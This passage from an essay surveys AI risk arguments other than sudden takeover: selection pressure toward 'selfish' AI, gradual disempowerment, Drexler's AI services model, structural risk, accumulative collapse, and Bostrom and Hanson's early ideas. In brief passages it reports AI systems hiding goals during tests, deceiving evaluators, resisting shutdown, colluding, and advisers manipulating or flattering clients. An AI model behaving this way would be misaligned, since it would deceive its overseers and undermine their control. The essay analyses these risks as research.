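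Hendrycks anticipates part of this objection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that developers choose which systems to keep, but competition largely determines their choices. A company that selects against selfish traits may end up with a weaker product, and someone else can still build the selfish version. A clever system may also hide selfish aims by behaving well during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide such aims only if it already had them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to explain it, each of many generations would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers reversing the trend.

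*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and concludes that AI is the opposite of selfish, since people select it for being useful. But a system can be useful to its buyer and harm others. For example, pricing software that helps landlords push up rents would sell well because it raises what tenants pay.

A mathematical model weakens the comparison with dog breeding. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line gets. Average fitness doesn't have to rise, because a system can design successors worse than itself. But it approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top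 of real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. In this model, humans can therefore control the allocation of resources throughout and still breed deceptive systems. Harris suggests rewarding objective performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement. The model is simplified, and its AI systems don't communicate or adapt to how humans behave.

Hendrycks also has some experimental support. *Evolving Deception* (2026) put six agents based on language models through 50 competitive scenarios and let them revise their own strategies. They drifted towards deception even where honesty remained viable, partly because deceptive strategies carried over better to new tasks. The agents could change without constraint, so the result supports Hendrycks on the direction of the pressure but doesn't show that developers would fail to counter it. Selection doesn't always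 push in that direction. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), it can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. Under other conditions, it favours no alignment at all.

### Whether selection brings influence-seeking back

Hendrycks wants to distinguish his account from that of earlier writers, who imagined a fanatical optimiser destroying us. He writes that evolutionary forces would "erode us" instead, and he doubts that a system obsessed with paperclips would last long among competitors without such an obsession. Yet he lists self-preservation and power-seeking among the traits that could help a system spread. A system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that isn't, and a system with more resources can do more for its owner and win more users.

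Selection can produce behavior that may look like influence-seeking even if no system works out that power would serve its goals. If a system behaves in a way that keeps it in use, others like it will follow. Thorstad's objection that agents may not pursue power just because it would be useful to them is therefore weaker against this argument. Boudry makes a similar distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), calling Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and saying that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions.

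The idea had a precedent in Part II of Christiano's account, where selection during training produces influence-seekers. Hendrycks extends the argument to selection after training, when customers and rival developers decide which systems spread.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" so broadly that much of what he describes involves no influence-seeking. An AI that puts people out of work counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at humans' expense. By that standard, a steam drill that replaced railway workers was also slightly selfish. Selection very probably favours AI that is selfish in this weak sense, but that doesn't explain why people couldn't switch it off, as they could a steam drill. To explain that, Hendrycks needs either systems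 that resist or a society too dependent on them to switch them off.

Hendrycks offers both. The first brings back much of the takeover argument, especially in what he calls "fitness convergence". If AI systems can edit their own values, those that care about anything besides spreading may lose out to those that don't, until the most successful systems deliberately pursue their own spread above all else. The second stays closer to Critch. Hendrycks points out that a group can produce results none of its members want, and imagines leaders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons but expect certain defeat without them. They might accept the gamble even though no AI system has sought power.

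Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerously selfish, but only if the systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. Humans would by then have lost control over which systems get copied, so selection would do more to explain how the loss became permanent than how it began. Hendrycks answers that no system has to escape for humans to lose control, because once people depend on a system, withdrawing it can become impractical, just as it is now too late to shut down the internet and build a more secure one.

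## The view that institutions serve people only while they need them

People find it hard to give up a technology they depend on, as Hendrycks says of the internet. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, is instead about how companies, states and cultures depend on people. Its authors are Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. A version appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2025 as the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

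Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them responsive: deliberate human acts, such as voting and buying, and their need for human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
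4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will chase the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The deliberate acts in the second claim are explicit alignment. The need for human work and thought produces implicit alignment, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A mine owner who cares nothing for the miners still has to pay enough to attract them and keep them healthy enough to dig, and their wages support a baker and a school. If machines take over the digging, he may go on supporting the village out of kindness, but he no longer has to.

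Explicit alignment partly depends on implicit alignment. A strike works because the employer loses money when people stay at home. A government that ignores an election risks its people refusing to work, pay taxes or fight for it. So if institutions stopped needing people, people could keep every formal right and find that using those rights achieves less.

Krueger puts the main argument more bluntly in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* (2026). He writes that companies and governments don't intrinsically care about you. They pursue things like quarterly profits, GDP or national security, and until now the best ways of getting them have involved humans.

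### The economy, the state and culture

Wages give people an income and a say in what companies produce, since companies make what customers will buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, most households lose their main source of income and, with it, their influence over what is produced. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Without that redistribution, more of the economy would produce for whoever still has money, including automated companies that buy from one another.

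States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce orders. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, as some states get theirs from oil, has little reason to give its citizens a voice. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they'll refuse, but automated forces remove that worry. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author adds that a bureaucracy staffed by humans can do only what people can think of and officials are willing to carry out. Law is limited in the same way, but if AI systems draft, interpret and enforce it, a citizen may need another AI just to find out what it requires.

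The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed human minds to remember them and pass them on, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, for example, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things can keep an idea in circulation whether or not it is good for the people who hear it. Nobody yet knows much about how ideas spread among AI systems, so Douglas has suggested experiments with hundreds of interacting agents.

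Two of the six authors have since helped to study how AI assistants affect individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for those that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

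In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The ratings fit the worry that culture will favor what appeals to people over what is good for them. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, and it provides little evidence about what institutions do once they stop needing people. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two may be linked, because people with AI assistants may outcompete people without them before AI replaces people outright. If the assistants distort what their users value, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while humans are still officially doing it.

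### Losing a share and losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome for each system. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but remain well off. In absolute disempowerment, they can't secure even their basic needs.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces | People can't afford the land, energy and food they need to live |
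| State | Public services work well, but citizens can't change the state's course | The state no longer protects people, and they can't protect themselves from it |
| Culture | People enjoy plenty of culture but no longer shape it | The dominant ideas harm people, who can't resist them |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy grows a hundredfold while the share of income that goes to humans falls from 60% to 3%. Total human income still rises fivefold, from 0.6 to 3 times the original economy's total income. But for every dollar people spend on what they want, about 32 dollars go to something else. Most people would probably experience this relative disempowerment as a boom.

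Economic theory allows for such a result. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), labour's share of GDP approaches zero as computing power grows, but wages stay above zero, settling at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Kulveit distrusts such models in general because, he argues in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), economists change a few numbers and assume that the basic structure of society stays the same. His objection is a reason to doubt reassuring forecasts, but it also makes absolute disempowerment harder to predict, since nobody can say what the new structure would be.

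### Why one system may not rescue another

If AI damages the economy, the state could repair it by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Households would have money to spend, so companies would have a reason to serve them. But people would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state needed them less. A worker can threaten to leave a bad employer, but someone who lives on a state payment can only vote or protest, which may have become less effective.

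Companies that profit from automation would also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. Success would bring them more money and therefore more influence. Cultural attitudes that might have protected human jobs would come under the same pressure. This is an example of the fifth claim, and it explains why Kulveit and colleagues don't think that fixing one system at a time will be enough. The redistribution example shows that the success of the repair would depend heavily on politics, so it might still work well in a country whose citizens kept firm control of their government.

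Jedlička objects that in the paper's feedback loops, each loss of influence leads to another and none provokes a reaction strong enough to slow the process. He thinks this treats technology as something that happens to society. He replies, using an image from the historian Alex Roland, that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

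The paper's mechanism suggests that resistance gets weaker the longer people wait, which partly answers Jedlička's objection. Dockworkers can stop a port while it needs them, but not after it has automated its cranes. The objection is therefore strongest for the early years, when people still have most of their leverage. It is a reason to think the catastrophe less likely, but it does not show that people could reverse it at a late stage.

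### What the argument needs from AI

Like the takeover argument, this one depends on very capable AI. The AI has to replace humans in nearly every role that gives them leverage, at a price that makes institutions want to use it. But it doesn't need goals of its own, because the harmful goals can belong to the company or ministry that uses it. Resistance can also fail because people have lost their leverage, without any AI defeating them.

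That is why the scenario requires no coordinated power-seeking, and why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent it. A state could replace its tax officials with AI systems that did exactly what the finance minister wanted, and citizens would still have lost the leverage they had when the state needed them. Four of the Kulveit group mentored a project that extends this argument to AIs that can be shut down, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025). The ability to shut AIs down protects people only if someone with the authority to do it is willing to accept the resulting losses.

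This means the paper does not rely on the claim that AI systems will seek power, though it still involves influence-seeking. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), Douglas writes that society already contains many influence-seeking patterns that nobody designed, even before machine learning adds new ones. A government department that always finds reasons for a larger budget might be an example. Kulveit similarly says in the LessWrong discussion that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

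The argument therefore depends on institutions that keep growing and protecting themselves even when this no longer helps people. Thorstad's criticism of the takeover argument is weaker here because such institutions already exist. But today's institutions consist largely of people, who can object, leak documents or resign, and it is much harder to observe whether an institution would behave the same way without them.

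The researchers who wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" don't regard takeover as a rival to their scenario. One of them wrote in the discussion that he cares about gradual disempowerment partly because it makes a takeover more likely, and conceded that the paper hardly explains the connection. Krueger thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that competition drives people to hand over power and race towards superintelligence at the same time, until a rogue AI emerges. If so, the two risks overlap and can't simply be added together.

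### Lost leverage without competition

Kulveit and colleagues discuss Critch's and Christiano's accounts as related work, and some readers took the Kulveit account for another one about competition. Competition does drive automation in it, as in Critch's production web, but Kulveit and colleagues explain the harm differently, by asking why companies would treat people well after automating.

A single world government with no rivals could slow automation without falling behind anyone, so the pressure in Critch's account would be gone, at least between countries. But if it automated its army, tax base and civil service anyway, because this was convenient, its citizens would lose their leverage without any outside competitor forcing the change. Conversely, in Critch's flash war scenario, rivalry kills everyone while both countries still need their people.

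Douglas asks which parts of the problem a world government would solve. He points out that politicians inside a government also compete, by building coalitions, flattering those above them and buying votes. He adds that technology can harm people without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do by strengthening one drive at the expense of the rest. He worries that people who see only competition will think that controlling it would solve the whole problem.

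That worry is reasonable, but the paper's main scenario still relies on competition to explain why people give up their leverage. A world government that understood the argument could decide to keep human soldiers and officials. If competition proved weak, people could still lose their leverage, but it would happen more slowly and in fewer places, and they would have more chances to stop it.

### From lost influence to catastrophe

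The sixth claim is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues argue briefly that disempowerment could end in extinction because it would be global and permanent, and human flourishing takes a lot of resources. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter asked how shareholders were supposed to lose their purchasing power. He argued that if AI-run companies make enormous profits, their owners should receive them, and an owner who wanted to fill the world with happy lizards could pay for it. He asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, that ends with AI systems in power and the last humans starving. He didn't see what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people.

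The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt added that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of today's GDP. Another commenter answered that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would cost closer to 100%. If the economy grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, food for everyone would cost about 0.01% of output and today's standard of living about 1%. But prices might rise, since the land and energy that support one person might instead run AI systems that do far more valuable work. Even if food became expensive, extinction would require everyone with the means to pay for human survival to stop caring about it, or to lose out to competitors over a very small expense.

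Douglas answers that ownership itself may not last. He doesn't expect property rights to protect human influence by default, and he notes that many existing models assume they will. He wants researchers to study historical parallels, including the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. Landowners can keep their land and still lose power when industry creates new wealth elsewhere. But British aristocrats did not starve, so the case supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, defends the conclusion that disempowerment would be absolute and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long in that state.

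Greenblatt and the commenter who asked about shareholders both thought it more likely that a few humans would end up with most of the power. Greenblatt admitted that this shouldn't reassure an ordinary person. That catastrophe would differ from the one in the paper because some humans would remain in control. The prediction also assumes that the owners' AI systems would keep serving them, which Kulveit later debated with the researcher Tom Davidson.

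The paper's conclusion doesn't depend on extinction, since permanent disempowerment would itself be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could keep their formal authority even after permanently losing their influence, and that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to that loss.

The argument is stronger here than it is for extinction. People whom no institution needs have little to bargain with, so they lose influence and find it hard to win back. That doesn't make recovery impossible, and the paper gives no estimate of how long their disempowerment would last. Douglas himself thinks that regulations to prevent gradual disempowerment are basically doomed in the long term but crucial in the short term, while people can still enforce them.

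## The view that superhuman AI need not be a single agent

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI systems don't need goals of their own. Six years earlier, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, had questioned whether superhuman AI would have to be a goal-directed agent.

### General ability without a general agent

Drexler thinks runaway AI progress is possible without a machine that improves itself. He was responding to a familiar picture in which a machine gets good enough at designing AI to improve itself, each improvement helps it make the next, and it ends up as a superintelligent agent. The mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of runaway process, an "intelligence explosion", in the 1960s.

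Drexler (2019) argues in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that AI systems, which come from research and development, will be able to perform more and more of the tasks that humans do now. He calls performing these tasks for people "providing services". Because research and development is itself a collection of tasks, he expects AI to gradually automate AI development too, with each advance speeding up the next. This process could eventually supply almost any service people ask for, including the development of new services. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), with "comprehensive" as the counterpart of "general" in artificial general intelligence.

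No single system has to do all the work of improving AI. One might search for better network designs while others design chips or write tests, and people choose which results to use. The improvement comes from the whole process, much as the car industry gets better at making cars although no car redesigns itself.

Translation is a central example in *Reframing superintelligence*. An excellent translator needs to know about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, because people write about all of them, but its task is only to translate the text it is given. Drexler writes that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Training a translator to be faster and more accurate, for example, would push it to spend less effort on anything else.

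Drexler takes the same approach to much broader tasks, such as curing cancer. Other researchers had worried that a superintelligent system given this task might kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler would divide the work among systems that model cells, run experiments, compare proposals and predict what patients would object to, and leave the important choices to physicians and regulators.

Some of these systems would be agents. A self-driving car plans and acts in the world, but its skills come from a central development process that pools the experience of many cars. In Drexler's model, AI development produces agents like this, but the development process doesn't have to be an agent itself.

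Drexler calls the model mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. He thinks companies already build AI in roughly this way, and he recommends that they continue. If the description is right, much of the safety comes from ordinary commercial practice; otherwise, someone has to persuade every developer to follow the recommendation.

### The premises Drexler disputes

The takeover argument starts from the claim that people will build very capable, goal-directed systems. Drexler doesn't deny that they could, but he thinks they have little practical reason to build the dangerous kind, which modifies itself and pursues goals without limits. He argues that a collection of services could do the same work and would be easier to build, test and correct. In Carlsmith's version of the argument, this challenges the premise about incentives but not the one about feasibility.

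Drexler also narrows the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, including one that ends in ten minutes. A system whose only goal is to finish a translation would waste time by collecting resources. On this view, the danger comes mainly from goals with no limit in time or scope, and Drexler thinks people can divide nearly all practical work into limited tasks. A time limit isn't a complete safeguard, though, because a very capable system might find a way to seize resources within it.

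Someone might still build a dangerous agent. Drexler expects that any such agent would appear in a world that already has superhuman services, so its opponents could use equally good advice and planning, and perhaps far greater resources, to contain it. This is an argument against the premise that AI systems will be able to overcome human resistance. Containment would require people to prepare in time and to have services they can trust.

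Drexler would make services trustworthy by having some systems propose plans and others look for flaws in them. He thinks collusion would be difficult if there were many systems with different training and information, no memory of earlier rounds and no way to see most of what the others did. A single honest critic could then expose a deception.

### The risks that remain

*Reframing superintelligence* has a section on the risks of a world of AI services. Criminals and hostile states could use the services, and even lawful uses could threaten jobs, privacy and military security. Some services would please the people they harm, as addictive games already do, and Drexler suspects that this problem may have no good solution.

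The services could also build dangerous agents for anyone who asked. Drexler mentions agents that try to make as much money as possible. He expects someone to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. His argument that such agents offer little practical value therefore doesn't imply that nobody will build them.

Another risk is that services might start to behave like an agent when they interact, even though nobody designed them to. Drexler points out that something similar already happens in the economy, where companies try to survive, gain resources and improve their technology. As a result, the whole economy moves towards the aims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis without anyone planning it. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, a word biologists use for the way plants grow towards light, and warns against mistaking them for a will.

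This brings his model close to the gradual-loss accounts. Critch's competing companies and the self-protecting institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe both have tropisms in this sense. Drexler writes that seeking power would make a service worse at its task but would come naturally to the organisations that use it. Replacing the single agent with services may therefore still leave companies and governments under pressure to seek power. But he doesn't explain how that pressure would lead humanity to lose control of its future. His model is compatible with the catastrophes in both accounts, but it gives no additional reason to expect them.

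When Drexler reviewed his model in 2023 in light of large language models, he wrote that he wanted to add to the takeover argument's concerns about agents, not replace them. He took the importance of those concerns for granted, and thought dangerous superintelligent agents might emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably. Even so, he expected the main threat to come from people who act irresponsibly, maliciously or out of a desire for power.

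### Whether competition favours open-ended agents

The main objection to Drexler's model is that competition will reward people who remove the limits. Critics argue that it gets harder to make sure a service is safe as it becomes more powerful, but that a combination of weak services may not be able to compete with a single agent. A chief executive, for example, has to plan years ahead and deal with hurricanes, lawsuits and new rivals, and it isn't clear that anyone could divide this job into short tasks without losing much of what makes a good executive valuable. An investor might also prefer giving one agent the broad instruction to earn money over constantly directing a set of services.

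*Delegated agents in practice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that software companies gain from personalising their services, a commercial incentive missing from Drexler's report. The work of an assistant that remembers a user's plans and acts on them for years is much less clearly limited than a translator's.

In reply, Drexler distinguishes between tactical and strategic decisions. He accepts that competition will push people to let AI guide missiles and trade shares, because humans are too slow. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest several excellent options. A leader in a hurry could skim them and choose by gut feeling. People can also take their time over a plan that machines carry out quickly. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy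 includes very fast counterstrikes. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, because handing it over would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

This is a good answer to the claim that human approval takes too much time, but approval may not amount to control. Critics replied that a chief executive who approves whatever an AI adviser recommends is more like a board member today, who can stop the company's managers but doesn't run the company. In Christiano's outer alignment failure story, people likewise choose between plans they can't judge on their merits.

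An adviser that is rewarded when things turn out well has a reason to manipulate its client into choosing whichever option it expects to score best. As a partial solution, Drexler suggests training advisers to predict how each option would turn out if the client chose it, so that they gain nothing from influencing the choice. As he concedes, competition may still favour advisers with appealing messages, because a client who prefers flattering advice may buy it elsewhere.

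### What the agents of 2026 settle

By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies use them in large teams. This disproves the prediction that advanced AI would consist only of passive tools, but Drexler did not make that prediction. He wrote that people would want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and an agent that repairs a program, reports back and stops is providing a service in his sense.

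His expectations about the technology have held up less well. He had imagined specialised systems for different services, but a single language model can translate, write programs and give advice. In 2023 he conceded that this significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

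The change also weakens one of his safeguards, which relies on differences between the systems that check one another. If a company uses copies of the same model to write a plan and to criticise it, the critic may miss the planner's mistakes even if neither is deceptive. Different training and instructions can make the copies less alike, but probably not as different as two systems built separately.

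AI development still resembles Drexler's distributed process. Companies use AI heavily to develop new AI, but they train, test and release it in separate stages, and people make many of the decisions.

The spread of agents therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is about agents with open-ended goals. It would be more informative to know how long agents work before a person gives them a new task, whether they pursue their own aims between tasks, and whether companies that allow this outperform those that don't.

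### Structural risk

Drexler argues that advanced AI need not be a single agent. A month after his report appeared, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that harm from AI need not have a single culprit either. They criticised the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use it unethically. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, but the important causes may come much earlier.

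They give the example of the railways before the First World War. Because the timetables were so closely linked, countries had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped start the war and make it larger, though others disagree. If it did, the railways contributed to a disaster while working as intended, and without anyone misusing them.

Taking a structural perspective means looking at how a technology changes the incentives around it. Nuclear deterrence requires each country to be able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden submarines and missiles, a country that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. This could lead to a nuclear war even if no AI system did any of the fighting.

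Incentives can also change how people use the technology. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

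Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking how much lower the risk would be if one person or system had behaved differently. If it would be hardly any lower, the cause is largely structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. They favour remedies that change everyone's incentives at once, through domestic regulation and international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

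*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this as essentially the same idea as Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, and notes that the category has vague boundaries and overlaps with accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes.

A takeover could also have structural causes. Rival companies might rush to release a power-seeking AI because each feared losing to the others. Competition would explain the rush, but the catastrophe would still depend on every premise of the takeover argument. The nuclear example depends on none of those premises, but it ends in a sudden war rather than a gradual loss of control. Whether a structural risk is independent of the takeover argument therefore depends on its particular chain of causes.

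### Accumulated harms and a trigger

In the conventional picture, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence abruptly causes extinction or permanent decline. She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

The process starts when separate AI systems cause local harms, for example through a faulty trading program or a campaign of fake videos. These harms spread through the links between economies, governments and armies, and make one another worse. Each harm also leaves society less able to correct the next. Eventually, society collapses after a shock it would have survived without this damage.

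A hospital's electricity supply shows how much difference this can make. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital has mains power, a generator and batteries, that each has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis, and that the failures are independent. All three fail together in one crisis in 1,000. If years of neglect raise each chance to 50%, all three fail in one crisis in eight. A fivefold increase in each supply's chance of failing therefore makes a complete blackout 125 times as likely. An attack that can disable all three at once would make a blackout even more likely.

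Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political resistance has kept governments from paying for an adequate basic income. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs.

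Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't trust the authorities trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario doesn't require any AI system to be superintelligent or seek power, so its premises are further from the takeover argument than Christiano's or Hendrycks's are. But the contrast between decisive and accumulative risk mixes speed with the number of systems responsible. A slow takeover by many power-seeking systems, which Carlsmith's argument allows, fits neither hypothesis well.

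The weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis is the claim that society could not recover. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread around the world, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that the damage would be permanent.

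In Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, humanity doesn't regain control because influence-seeking systems outlast the collapse. Survivors of Kasirzadeh's scenario would face ruined infrastructure and perhaps terrible wars, but no opponent determined to stop them from rebuilding. Unless the wars killed nearly everyone, her scenario makes a stronger case for a global catastrophe than for an existential one. She allows for this weaker reading, and much of her advice would still apply.

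That advice combines central control of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that watch for accumulating harm in particular sectors, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Critics might object that so many small harms interact in ways too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and a reason to monitor more closely, but she acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that society was near a threshold. She proposes computer simulations to find out. For now, the best evidence for her mechanism comes from smaller cascades, such as power cuts and market crashes, whose damage people have usually been able to repair.

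## Who took which ideas from whom

Bostrom made the takeover argument famous in 2014, but in a 2002 paper he had already given an early version of it and described a gradual loss of human values. The gradual-loss accounts therefore did not simply grow out of the takeover argument.

### Bangs and whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach a more advanced stage. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation arises, then gradually and permanently loses nearly everything we value. The names come partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men".

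Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek. In the bang scenario, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom referred readers to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky for more on this danger.

The main whimper has a different cause. Bostrom explained it in eleven steps, which come to roughly this:

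1. Digital minds can reproduce almost instantly, so they could evolve much faster than humans do.
2. The activities we value may not be the most productive ones, so anyone who spends resources on such "hobbies" is at a disadvantage.
3. If property rights hold, the hobbyists keep what they own but their share of the total shrinks. If property rights fail, the hobbyists probably die out.
4. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but societies that didn't do this would outcompete it.
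5. The only solution may therefore be a singleton.

The third step closely resembles the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's paper, but not for this distinction, so they may have borrowed it or thought of it themselves.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom expanded the argument he had circulated as a draft in May 2001. He imagined "uploads", human minds copied into computers, that pay specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make decisions about their lives. More efficient competitors replace the uploads that keep doing these things themselves. The result could be a rich and complex economy with nobody conscious left to enjoy it.

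Bostrom raised this as a possibility, to show that past progress doesn't guarantee future progress. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom (2009) put recent economic growth at about 3% a year and population growth at just over 1%. But if uploads could double their numbers in days, no economy could keep up, and average income would fall until low incomes limited further copying.

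He also concluded that laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values could not prevent this kind of decline on their own. So in 2004 he already saw gradual loss as a danger that could remain after people had dealt with hostile AI.

His remedy, a singleton, could take the form of an overwhelmingly powerful but benevolent superintelligence. Someone who feared whimpers might therefore want to build the kind of machine that makes takeover possible. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could increase other risks, such as permanent worldwide oppression.

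Bostrom published the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in 2012, a decade after he wrote about "whimpers", his term for existential risks in which what we value gradually disappears. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, brought both lines of argument together. Kulveit and colleagues quote its image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after it has eliminated human consciousness.

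### Copied minds and colonists

Much of the reasoning about whimpers came from the economist Robin Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy human minds before they could build human-level AI. He expected cheap copying to make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Most of the copied minds, or uploads, would value life even when it was hard or short, and they would reproduce quickly. Wages would fall, although total wealth should rise.

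Hanson later explained the fall in wages to Gizmodo, using the word "em" for an emulated mind:

wage = cost of running the em + training cost ÷ number of trained copies + the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job

Suppose, with invented figures, that running an em costs $5,000 a year, training one for a year-long job costs $1 million, and the trained em can be copied 10,000 times. Training adds only $100 per copy, so the wage falls to about $5,100 plus the extra pay. That is enough for an em to live on, but not for most humans in rich countries. Hanson reached a similar result for AI in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Machines raise wages at first by making workers more productive, but wages can fall once machines do most of the jobs.

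Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied the idea of selection to space travel. He assumed that colonists have different values, that each colony makes its own choices, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system. After enough time, the colonists at the frontier will be the ones whose behaviour keeps them there. The frontier moves at this speed:

distance of each journey ÷ (time spent at each star + time in flight)

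Suppose, again with invented figures, that each journey covers 50 light years and takes 100 years. Patient colonists spend 400 years at each star before sending out new ships, and hasty ones spend 100 years. After 10,000 years, the patient colonists have spread 1,000 light years from home and the hasty ones 2,500. Even if the patient colonists held everything within their reach, they would hold only about 6% of the volume the hasty ones have reached (1,000³ ÷ 2,500³).

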